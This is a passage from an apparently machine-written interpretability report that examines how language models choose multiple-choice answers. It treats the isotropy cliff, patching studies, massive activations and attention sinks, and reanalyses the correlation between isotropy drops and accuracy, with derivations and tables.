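$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{altered}} + \left(w^\top h_{\text{clean}} - w^\top h_{\text{altered}}\right) w$$

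They did this at the line breaks after the two swapped options. Each option received the value from the clean option with the same letter in one version, and with the same content in the other. They also tried copying the whole vector.

| What they copied | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
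| One direction, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole vector, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Whole vector, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Wong and colleagues take the first two rows as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter. A simpler reading is that the direction marks an option as correct or incorrect. If white is the right colour in both prompts, matching options by content copies the mark from white to white, so the patch should have no effect. Matching them by letter puts the mark on the wrong option, and the model tends to choose that option.

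Under either interpretation, changing one direction at two earlier tokens has a large effect on the answer, especially in Llama. This is causal evidence that the model evaluates the options before the last token and uses the results.

The last row shows that each option's letter is already available at its line break. Wong and colleagues swapped the letters but left the options in place. Copying the whole vector by content then brought back the old letter, so the vector must have included it. The model apparently stores a letter with each option as it reads the list, and the letter that appears late is the winning option's.

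The signal for the overall winner behaved differently. When Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that the four-way probe uses, there was almost no effect at the end of the list or at the word "Answer". The effect grew at the colon and rose sharply at the opening bracket, where faithfulness sometimes exceeded 1. So the probe can read the winner at the end of the list, but changing the signal there barely affects the answer. The last token may use information from the individual options instead of this summary, or the model may keep copies of the winner at other tokens. The probe could also have missed the part of the signal that affects the answer.

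The sharp rise at the bracket fits the earlier guess that the inline layout shows no cliff because it stops before the bracket.

### Preparing for a letter before choosing one

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier stage, in which the model determines what kind of answer the prompt requires. The study used a trained lens to read the intermediate layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on four fixed-answer tasks, with four worked examples in each prompt.

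In roughly the first half of each model, the valid answers (the four letters for MMLU, "positive" and "negative" for film reviews) rose together to the top of the ranking. The models then selected among them in the second half. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

Such a preference fits the earlier sign that early decoding gives the same letter for every question just before the isotropy cliff. By then the last token may already encode that the next token should be a letter, but almost nothing about which one. If so, we should not expect the vectors for different questions to separate by answer.

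Gupta and colleagues tested the two stages by patching between tasks. They took the vector at the position where the model was about to classify a review and copied it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they patched beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

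This shows that the later vector determines which set of answers the model uses, but not where the model selects an answer from that set, because a vector that encoded only "reply with a sentiment word" would cause the same switch. Patching between two MMLU questions with different answers, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, is a better test of that selection.

Gupta and colleagues also proposed locating the transition at the earliest layer where the highest-ranked tokens are exactly the permitted answers. For MMLU, the top four must be A, B, C and D. This rule matched the switch under patching in three of the models but picked too late a layer in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" ranked among the top answers for film reviews, although it was not an option, and a lowercase letter sometimes took one of the top four places on MMLU. The model had evidently narrowed down its answers, but the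 rule required an exact list of tokens. Any method that relies on particular output tokens to find a transition layer could fail in the same way.

### Is the transition an arrival or a decision?

Qwen3-8B plausibly produces its answer in the following sequence. As it processes the options, it marks how likely each one is to be correct and stores its letter and position. At the last token, it first prepares to output a letter, but not yet a specific one. Around layer 24, attention brings in the position or letter of the option marked most likely to be correct. The last-token vectors then separate into groups, and isotropy falls.

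Interventions support several of these steps, though not all in the same model. Patching shows that changing the marks on the options changes the answer in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and that the answer reaches the last token within a few layers in Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models can also represent an answer's position separately from its label.

The link to the isotropy cliff is an inference, because none of these patching studies measured isotropy. Coskun and colleagues intervened at the cliff by removing the strongest directions of variance, but this could not separate the chosen answer from its letter. The match in depth and the clusters by answer make the link likely. To confirm it, researchers would have to patch the last token in Qwen3-8B on the same prompts and check whether the answer first switches at layer 24.

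Even if the link holds, the model could also be choosing the answer in the layer where it arrives. Attention turns match scores into shares that add up to 1, and it exaggerates the differences between them. If four options had scores of 6, 2, 2 and 2, a head would take about 95% of its information from the first. A head that reads the mark on each option could therefore turn four separate evaluations into a nearly all-or-nothing choice within one layer. The model would then select an option at the transition, even though it evaluated the options earlier.

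The winner is already readable at the end of the list, which suggests that the model has chosen by then, but changing that signal has almost no effect on the answer. One test would be to change the marks on the options only in layers after the winner becomes readable. If the answer still changed, the model would probably be comparing the options at the last token.

### What prompts without letters would reveal

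Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found a weaker version of the hard decision layer on mathematical word problems without answer letters. Gupta and colleagues' film-review task also had no answer letters, but in Pythia-6.9B the average ranking favoured "positive" up to the last layer, so it showed no abrupt choice around mid-depth.

A fair test without answer letters could use questions whose answers always come from the same four words, such as four colours. The prompt would list the colours in random order without labels, and the model would have to reply with the word. Deleting the letters from Coskun and colleagues' prompts would not be a fair test, because their questions have thousands of different answers. The last-token vectors could not then form four large groups, so isotropy might not fall even if the model made each choice just as abruptly.

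If the vectors still separated by colour at layer 24 in Qwen3-8B, the transition would not be specific to letters and would probably mark where the word the model is about to output appears, whatever that word is. If they separated first by the place of the answer and later by colour, this would suggest that the model looks up words and letters in the same way. If they separated only gradually, the isotropy cliff would probably be sharp because the model has to name a letter.

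Shuffling the letters in the existing prompts would be even easier and would show whether the groups at the cliff correspond to the option letters or to their positions. The result would need some care to interpret in Qwen3-8B, because Wong and colleagues found that shuffling substantially changed how this model represents the option letters. Shuffling might therefore move the transition as well as reveal what it contains.

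## Does falling isotropy show more than that the answers have separated?

Falling isotropy probably shows little more than that the answers have separated. Once the questions split into four groups by answer letter, isotropy must fall if the groups move far enough apart. In most of the five models, the groups separate by about enough to explain how much more concentrated the variance becomes. The abrupt separation really happens inside the model, but the sharp drop in isotropy seems to be mainly another way of measuring it.

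Coskun and colleagues describe their results as confirming the proof in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that clusters and isotropy conflict. But if clusters necessarily lower isotropy, the fall in isotropy is not separate evidence about what the model is doing.

### Why separated answers lower isotropy

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* uses distances between points to prove that labelled groups can be both well separated and perfectly isotropic only if no two points share a label. Groups are well separated when points with the same label lie close together and points with different labels lie far apart. Perfect isotropy, according to the paper, requires every pair of points to be far apart, including pairs with the same label.

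This is too strong as a general claim. The derivation leaves out the denominator of a cosine, as the paper acknowledges, and without it the formula rewards a large total spread instead of an even one. The claim fails, for example, when a tight cluster of points sits at each corner of a regular tetrahedron. The clusters are perfectly separated, but the variance is equal in all three dimensions, so IsoScore is 1.

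The conclusion does hold when there are far fewer groups than dimensions, as in a language model. The total variance has two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The second part comes from the distances between the four group centres, which can differ in at most three directions. Moving the groups apart therefore concentrates the variance of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream in those directions.

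Suppose the vectors vary in 100 directions with a variance of 1 in each, so the participation ratio is 100. Four equally common answers then move apart, which adds 50 to the variance in three of the directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(97 + 3 \times 51)^2}{97 + 3 \times 51^2} = \frac{250^2}{7{,}900} \approx 7.9$$

If these 100 directions were the whole space, IsoScore would fall from 1 to 0.07, even though four answers have only moved apart and nothing has changed inside any group.

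*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* also tested the conflict on real data. It took existing sentence and word vectors and adjusted the vectors themselves until a linear classifier could label them. Over 1,000 steps the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell, with correlations between the two scores of −0.81 to −0.98 on four tasks. These vectors could move freely, whereas a model's inner layers also serve other purposes, and the paper calls the isotropy of inner layers a more delicate question. The groups' abrupt separation within a single layer is a property of the model that the paper's mathematics does not explain.

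### Is the separation large enough?

If a layer only adds variance in a few directions, the many weak directions keep their variance but hold a smaller share of the total. In the published figures for Qwen3-8B, the directions beyond the 50 strongest hold 36.6% of the variance at layer 23 and 21.1% at layer 24. If the absolute variance in those directions stayed the same, roughly 42% of the variance at layer 24 is new.

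The silhouette score gives another estimate. For four equally common groups with equally distant centres and the same internal spread, it is approximately

$$s \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{4B}{3W}}}$$

where $B$ is the variance between groups and $W$ the variance within them. Qwen3-8B's score of 0.27 implies that about 40% of the variance lies between the answer groups.

| Model | New variance at L+1, from the weak directions | Variance between answer groups at L+1, from the silhouette score |
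|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 15% |

In Mistral-7B, about 6 of the 15 percentage points were already there before the drop, which brings the two estimates together. Llama-3.2-3B is the exception, but its silhouette score may be too low for this purpose, because the score groups questions by the correct answer and the model gets about 22% of them wrong.

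The match is encouraging, but the calculation is crude because real groups are not evenly spaced and the two columns may come from different prompts. A better test, using vectors Coskun and colleagues already have, would subtract from each question's vector the average for all questions with the same predicted letter, then recompute IsoScore at both layers. If separation fully explains the drop in isotropy, the drop should disappear. If isotropy still falls, the model is also changing the groups internally, for example by compressing them.

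### Wrong answers, unsure answers and more options

If the drop comes from separation by output letter, questions the model gets wrong should cluster with the wrong letter it chose. In Qwen3-8B, the clusters matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones (ARI of 0.94 against 0.65 on OpenBookQA). The model's mistakes are enough to explain this gap, because it answers 85.6% of the questions correctly and, if its errors are spread evenly over the other letters, its own answers have an ARI of 0.65 with the correct ones. There is no sign that the clusters contain the right answer when the model outputs a wrong one. The clusters also match the model's own answers better in Qwen2.5-3B (0.58 against 0.41), Llama-3.1-8B (0.39 against 0.26) and Mistral-7B (0.39 against 0.19). We would expect this under any explanation that ties the clusters to the output, so the result is consistent with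 separation but doesn't distinguish it from those other explanations.

Uncertainty should make the drop in isotropy smaller. When a model is uncertain between B and C, the vector plausibly ends up somewhere between the two groups. If every question in the example moved only half as far, the added variance would be a quarter as large, and the participation ratio would fall to 29 instead of 7.9. This alone could produce some correlation between the size of the drop and accuracy.

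Having more answer options should also make the fall in isotropy smaller. Seven groups can differ in up to six independent directions, and spreading the same added variance over six directions gives a participation ratio of 15. If the seven groups move only half as far, the ratio is 46.

On MMLU-Pro, which has seven options and much lower accuracy, isotropy mostly rose slightly. The example cannot produce a rise because it starts from a perfectly even spread. Real layers start with a few strong directions and many weak ones, and a little extra variance in weak directions makes the spread more even. Suppose the groups separate along $m$ directions that had almost no variance before, and let $x$ be the added variance divided by the variance already present. Then

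$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{before}}} = \frac{(1+x)^2}{1 + x^2\,\mathrm{PR}_{\text{before}}/m}$$

If the participation ratio starts at 50, which is typical of the peak before the cliff, separation into four groups raises isotropy until $x$ reaches about 0.13 and then lowers it. With seven groups, the turning point is about 0.27, and isotropy rises by at most 12%.

So the answers to MMLU-Pro questions could begin to separate at the usual layer even while isotropy rises. Alternatively, the transition could move to a later layer on this exam. Silhouette scores for those questions would help to decide between the two explanations. Either way, if isotropy does not drop, that does not establish that the answers failed to separate.

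### Three measures of one change

At the cliff, isotropy falls, CKA dips and nearest neighbours begin to share an answer. In the worked example, a single change produces all three effects, so they may not be separate confirmations.

CKA between the example's two layers is $100/(10 \times 88.9)$, or 0.11, although 97 of the 100 directions have not changed at all. The three new directions hold 61% of the variance but 99% of the sum of squared variances, which is what CKA uses. Under the assumptions of the formula above,

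$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + x^2\,\mathrm{PR}_{\text{before}}/m}}$$

The formula for CKA contains the same term as the formula for isotropy, so both measures must fall once the separation between the answers is large. CKA can dip sharply even if most of the representation stays the same, although Coskun and colleagues describe the dip as "a massive restructuring of the embedding manifold". CKA would then return to almost 1, as they observed, because the residual stream carries the separated groups forward.

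Purity rises for the same reason. In the example, two questions with the same answer are typically about 14 units apart and two with different answers about 24, so nearly all of a question's closest neighbours share its answer.

The agreement between the three measures still rules out two alternatives. If the arrangement of prompts had changed without variance becoming concentrated, only CKA would have dipped. If one direction unrelated to the answer had grown, isotropy and CKA would have fallen while purity stayed flat. Purity adds the most here because it is the only measure of the three that uses the answers.

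*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) measured how such geometric quantities vary together across the outputs of 27 text-embedding models on 11 datasets. Four underlying components accounted for 91% of the variation, and isotropy, clustering and some measures of dimension were the main contributors to the same component. The study compared whole models, so it does not show how closely these measures move together from layer to layer. Three of the researchers later worked on the isotropy cliff.

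Intrinsic dimension can stay roughly constant when groups separate, because TwoNN depends on distances to near neighbours. In the worked example, a point's nearest neighbours may change as the groups move apart, but each group still varies in 100 directions, as the whole cloud did before, so the estimate hardly changes. Rudman and colleagues demonstrated the effect by stretching a flat cloud along one axis. As the variance on that axis rose from 1 to 75, the effective number of directions fell from 2.00 to 1.03, while an estimator based on near neighbours still gave 2.0.

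Coskun and colleagues take the flat profile as a reason to study decisions with isotropy rather than intrinsic dimension. The profile also suggests that the arrangement of questions within each group changes little at the cliff, as one would expect if the main change there were the separation of the answers.

### Known faults of the measures

**Outlying directions.** A single direction can cause a large drop in isotropy without any answers separating. If one of 100 equal directions grows from a variance of 1 to 100, the participation ratio falls from 100 to 3.9. A few huge coordinates can cause such a drop, and so can one token's vector in a study that pools tokens. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later version of IsoScore, like the original, depends only on the list of variances, so it measures how uneven the spread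 is but not which directions cause it. In the paper's example, a cloud with variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.001 scores 0.07. Removing the two strongest directions removes 99% of the variance, yet the score moves closer to 0 because one remaining direction still has 1,000 times the variance of the other.

IsoScore divides by width, so a representation with 50 effective directions scores about 0.012 if it is 4,096 wide and 0.024 if it is 2,048 wide. Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare models of different widths. Changes in log IsoScore, which Coskun and colleagues use for most comparisons, largely avoid the problem.

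Rudman and colleagues recommend measuring isotropy with orders of magnitude more points than dimensions. Coskun and colleagues had fewer than three times as many points as dimensions in every model. This matters less than it seems, because the error depends on how many directions the cloud uses. The instability that *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* set out to fix arose with 700 points in 768 dimensions, in a fairly isotropic cloud with a true score of 0.86. The finite-sample formula from Chun and colleagues implies that a sample this small would roughly halve the measured participation ratio of such a cloud, but that sampling 5,000 prompts would barely change the ratio for a cloud with 50 effective directions.

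CKA tends to come out too high in small samples, but this should also matter little here. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA can be high even between random, unrelated matrices, but with 5,000 prompts and 50 effective directions, this false similarity should be only about 0.01. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilised at about 10,000 images, so repeating the analysis with more prompts would still be a sensible check.

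*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) altered one principal component at a time and found that the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance, while the effect on a related score grows only in proportion to the variance. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that adding enough irrelevant noise also lowers CKA between two otherwise identical representations.

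A dip in isotropy confined to three directions can have a cause other than the separation of four answers. Liu and colleagues traced a dip in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to the strongest few directions, and it also appeared with general instructions and school mathematics, which have no answer letters to separate.

Purity's chance level rises when a model gives one answer most of the time. When Coskun and colleagues removed ten directions at L+1 in Llama-3.2-3B, purity by the model's own answers rose from 0.39 to 0.69 at L−2, an earlier layer that the intervention could not have affected. The vectors there were the same, but the model's answers had changed. The model was presumably choosing one letter most of the time, so neighbours often matched by chance. ARI, which corrects for chance matches, stayed near 0.

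### What a redundant measure is still good for

A measure that only reflects separation can still show at which layer the answers separate. Isotropy and CKA require no correct answers or list of permitted output tokens, so researchers can use them on unlabelled prompts, as Liu and colleagues did with CKA.

Isotropy can also reveal a change that early decoding mostly misses, as it does in Qwen2.5-3B.

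Using several measures together helps even when they are correlated. Rottach and colleagues could identify which of the 27 models had produced a set of embeddings with 66% accuracy using all their measures, compared with 39% using the best single measure and 44% using a version of the full set compressed to a few components. The correlated measures therefore still held some separate information.

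In a new model, a drop in isotropy with little change in intrinsic dimension is a reasonable sign that either the vectors have separated into a few groups or their variance has grown along a few directions. Grouping the vectors by the model's own answers would show which.

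## What does a prompt-independent transition with a known cause look like?

Researchers understand the cause of another sharp transition much better than that of the isotropy cliff. In one of the early layers, the vector of the first token suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. This happens at the same layer for nearly every prompt, and preventing it removes most of the accompanying change in geometry. But the first token comes before the question, so its vector cannot contain the answer. A transition can therefore be sharp, independent of the prompt and causally explained without being where the model computes its answer.

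### A few enormous numbers

The growth comes from a few coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these extreme values "massive activations" and defined them as values above 100 that are at least around 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer outputs about 40,000 numbers, and at most four are massive activations. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2, always in the same two coordinates, and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They occur at the first token and, in this model, at the first full stop or line break.

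The values are also almost the same whatever the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and measured accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests. Setting the values to zero cut average accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, no better than guessing, but replacing them with their mean over other texts left it at 68.94%. The model needs these values, but they carry no information about the particular question. With only the zeroing test, layer 2 might have looked like the place where the model works out its answers.

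### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) connected massive activations to two effects that researchers had previously studied separately. One is the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention despite having little useful content. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of the head's attention, averaged over tokens. The other is the compression valley, a drop in entropy in the middle layers that Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Layer by Layer*.

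This entropy describes the tokens of a single prompt. Put their vectors into a matrix, one row per token, and let $p_j$ be the share of the total squared length that lies along the $j$-th strongest direction. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

It is low when a few directions hold most of the squared length.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. When the first token's norm (the length of its vector) rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits and nearly all heads formed sinks. In Pythia-410M, this always happened at layer 5. Code, web text and harder mathematics gave similar results. In Pythia models saved during training, the three effects emerged together around step 1,000 of 143,000, so the architecture and the measure do not produce them without training.

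The fall in entropy follows from a short theorem. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The strongest direction holds at least as much squared length as any other direction we might pick, so pick the one in which the first token's vector points. That vector contributes all of $M$. Each of the others contributes the part of its squared length that lies along the same direction, and together these parts make up some fraction $\alpha$ of $R$. Dividing by the total and writing $c = M/R$ gives

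$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R} = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens after the first, and their vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another and to the first token's vector. Then $R = 100$ and $\alpha = 0$. If the first token's vector also has length 1, the entropy is $\log_2 101$, or 6.7 bits. If that vector grows to a length of about 99.5, then $M = 9{,}900$ and $c = 99$. The strongest direction now holds 99% of the total squared length, and the entropy falls to 0.15 bits.

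The other 100 vectors have not changed in this example, so "compression" is misleading if readers take it to mean that the model has discarded information about them. Each layer also normalises every token's vector separately before using it, which removes the difference in length that lowered the entropy. Skean and colleagues interpreted the valley as the model filtering out unneeded detail. The middle layers may still do this, but a fall in entropy is poor evidence for it when one token can cause the whole fall.

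Other measurements conflict on whether representations are most useful in the valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes worked best between 25% and 75% of depth, where entropy is low. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts separate cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy has begun to rise.

### Preventing the growth

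To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues left out the MLP output for the first token only, at the layers where its norm normally jumps, so that these layers added only the attention output $a_\ell$ to its vector:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell$$

In Llama-3-8B, doing this in the first layer was enough to keep the first token's norm within about twice that of the other tokens. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink dropped from at least 85% to zero.

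Other models build up the norm in several stages. To eliminate the compression, the researchers had to intervene at layer 0 and layers 5 to 7 in Pythia-410M, and at layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2-7B. Blocking a single stage reduced it only partly. Gemma-7B reaches the same imbalance differently. Its first token has a large norm from the start, and the early layers shrink the other tokens' vectors.

The link to entropy is mathematical, so it holds in any model. The link to attention sinks is less general, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that sinks sometimes persist when the compression is gone. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three largest coordinates at fixed, ordinary values throughout the model. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. It did not fall in GPT-2 or Pythia-410M, although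 all three models became much worse at predicting text. The test used only eight sequences, and its Pythia-410M result conflicts with an experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in which capping that model's largest values generally weakened its sinks.

Training models from scratch gives clearer evidence that sinks can form without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, changing one design choice at a time. Normalising each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the proportion of sinks only from 46.0% to 44.7%. The modified model predicted text slightly better than the original. Neither effect requires the other, and they occur together in standard models because of how those models normalise their vectors.

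### One layer or several?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the growth in each of ten models to a single layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. They studied it most closely in Qwen3-4B, where it is layer 7. Before the MLP, the model normalises each vector and multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor. At layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large factors, so it comes out of this step much larger than the others. The MLP then amplifies it, the residual stream carries the result forward, and strong sinks appear in the next layer.

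Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why the change is so abrupt. For the affected coordinates, the MLP's output is approximately

$$f_k(h) \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Because of the square, doubling the part of the input that lies along $s$ quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they all grow together. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks add values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

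When the researchers replaced the MLP with a single linear layer, massive activations built up gradually and peaked at 688, but sinks still formed. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the growth is also gradual in some existing models, such as Phi-2 and OPT. Whether the transition is sharp therefore depends on the design of the layers, and sinks can form without a sharp transition.

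The single-layer account is too simple even for some models with a sharp change. When Shi and colleagues removed the MLP from the emergence layer, the first token's vector still became very large in the middle layers, though it shrank later. They put the emergence layer of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 4, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that both the fourth and fifth layers contribute. The disagreement is larger for Llama. Blocking the first layer's MLP output was enough to prevent the growth in Llama-3-8B, but Shi and colleagues place the emergence at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two Llama versions might differ, or the norm might grow in several steps and each study picked a different one.

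### Why the layer hardly depends on the prompt

Part of this stability is guaranteed. In a decoder-only model, the first token attends only to itself, so nothing later in the prompt can affect its vector. In the many models that start every prompt with the same special token, the first token's vector at any given layer is therefore the same for every prompt, and its norm must jump at the same layer.

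Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which has no special starting token, on several kinds of task and on inputs from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens long. The jump was always at layer 7. The length could not have mattered, for the same reason, so the test is informative only because the first word varied. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the effect of the first word much more thoroughly by putting every token in a model's vocabulary in first position. In all seven models, more than 98% of the tokens produced massive activations, and in Qwen3-8B 99.93% did. They attribute this to the position itself. When a token attends only to itself, attention applies the same fixed transformation in every prompt, which turns the vector towards the direction $s$ that the MLP amplifies.

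The isotropy cliff has no such guarantee, because the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Finding the cliff consistently at the same layer across layouts is therefore more informative than finding the first token's jump consistently at one layer. It is also less surprising that the cliff nearly disappears in some layouts than it would be if the jump did.

### A different event from the isotropy cliff

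Both transitions concentrate variance or squared length in a few directions, but the compression valley is measured across the tokens within one prompt, while the isotropy cliff is measured across the last tokens of thousands of prompts. If Coskun and colleagues had recorded the first token instead, prompts with the same opening token would all have given the same vector, leaving no variance to measure.

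The two events are also far apart in the three models for which both layers are available:

| Model | Massive activations emerge | First layer after the isotropy drop | Total layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 24 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 17 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 19 | 32 |

Differences in numbering could shift these by a layer, which would not matter here. The later cancellation happens in the last two layers of Qwen3-8B, so it is not the cliff either.

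Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also used early decoding on four sets of multiple-choice questions, including ARC-Easy. In the larger models, accuracy stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of depth and then rose sharply, many layers after the massive activations appeared. This rise falls well inside what they describe as a single compressed phase, from about 20% to 85% of depth, so the boundaries of that phase do not mark where the model's choice of answer becomes readable.

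The early transition may explain one boundary found on ordinary text. Goel and colleagues separated Qwen3-4B's early layers from its middle layers between layers 6 and 7, where Shi and colleagues see the massive activations emerge. The match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check whether such a boundary still appears when the first token is left out.

### What still depends on the prompt

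The attention sinks vary in strength even when the first token's norm does not. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on 20,000 educational web texts and compared the texts with the strongest sinks to those with the weakest. Attention to the first token differed mainly in the middle and last layers, while the early layers mixed information between tokens almost equally in both groups. Some heads apparently attend to the first token by default and look elsewhere when a text contains something they respond to.

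The text can also affect the depth of the entropy valley. Skean and colleagues found that repeating more tokens lowered entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, and that random tokens raised it in the first few layers. The text can even change which token has the massive activation. According to *House of Cards* (2024), in Mistral-7B it is the first full stop unless the prompt begins with the special starting token.

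Because of these differences, a researcher who detects the transition by counting heads with sinks could find a weak transition in one prompt and a strong one in another, even though the first token's vector grew identically in both. The size of an effect can depend on the prompt even if its cause does not, so a smaller isotropy drop in one layout does not by itself show that the model did something different.

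## Does a larger transition mean higher accuracy?

Models answer more accurately where isotropy drops more, but most of this correlation comes from comparing easy exams with hard ones. Within a single exam, the correlation is strong in some models and nearly absent in Qwen3-8B, the model with the clearest transition. The size of the drop is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will answer a particular question correctly.

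### What the published correlation measures

Coskun and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare accuracy with the change in log IsoScore from layer L to layer L+1. This correlation ranks the values of each quantity and measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation between the change in isotropy and accuracy was −0.78 in Qwen2.5-3B, −0.82 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.90 in Qwen3-8B, and −0.92 in both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Across all five models it was −0.84. A fall in isotropy is a negative change, so these strong negative correlations mean that accuracy tends to be higher where isotropy falls more.

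The change in intrinsic dimension across the same layers barely correlated with accuracy overall (0.03), with correlations between −0.25 and 0.40 in individual models. Coskun and colleagues conclude that isotropy predicts accuracy better. However, the comparison is biased towards isotropy because they chose these layers partly for the large change in isotropy there. Intrinsic dimension falls gradually over many layers, so a fairer comparison would use its whole decline.

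Each data point is one condition, meaning one exam in one layout with a given number of worked examples. For instance, one point is for Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA in the block layout with two examples, where it scored 85.5% and its log IsoScore changed by −0.55. Each model has 48 points, 12 for each exam. Because no point represents a single question, the correlation cannot show whether a model is more likely to be right on the questions whose vectors separate most clearly.

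### Most of the correlation comes from the exams

These are Qwen3-8B's results on each exam, averaged over the 12 conditions:

| Exam | Average accuracy | Range of accuracy | Average change in log IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.6% | 32.0% to 51.5% | +0.09 |
| Head-QA | 75.7% | 73.4% to 77.1% | −0.30 |
| OpenBookQA | 84.2% | 80.1% to 86.3% | −0.49 |
| ARC-Easy | 93.6% | 92.4% to 94.0% | −0.57 |

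Easier exams have larger average drops. This alone can produce a strong correlation across all 48 points, even if accuracy and isotropy are unrelated within every exam.

To see how strong, imagine shuffling the isotropy changes at random among the 12 conditions of each exam. This would destroy any link within an exam but preserve the differences between exams. The expected correlation after shuffling is

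$$\rho_{\text{exams}} = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,(\bar a_t - \bar r)(\bar b_t - \bar r)}{N(N^2-1)/12}$$

where $N$ is the number of conditions, $n_t$ is the number in exam $t$, $\bar a_t$ and $\bar b_t$ are that exam's average ranks for accuracy and isotropy change among all $N$, and $\bar r$ is the average of all the ranks. In Qwen3-8B, with the exams in the order of the table, the average accuracy ranks are 6.5, 18.5, 30.5 and 42.5, and the average isotropy ranks are 42.5, 30.0, 16.4 and 9.1. The result is −0.89, compared with the published −0.90.

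Coskun and colleagues don't report this figure or the correlations within each exam, but both can be calculated from the accuracies and isotropy changes in their appendix. The last five columns below were calculated for this report from those values, leaving out three Head-QA conditions with four examples (one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Mistral-7B).

| Model | Published, all exams | Differences between exams alone | Within MMLU-Pro | Within Head-QA | Within OpenBookQA | Within ARC-Easy |
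|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.90 | −0.89 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.78 | −0.62 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.82 | −0.70 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.92 | −0.78 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.92 | −0.78 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In Qwen3-8B, differences between exams account for nearly all of the correlation between transition size and accuracy. In the other four models they account for most of it, but the two are also moderately or strongly correlated within several exams. Within MMLU-Pro, where isotropy hardly drops, there is no consistent correlation in any model.

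### The working for one exam

Here is the calculation for Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA. Rank 1 is the lowest accuracy in one ranking and the largest drop in the other, and tied values get the average of their ranks.

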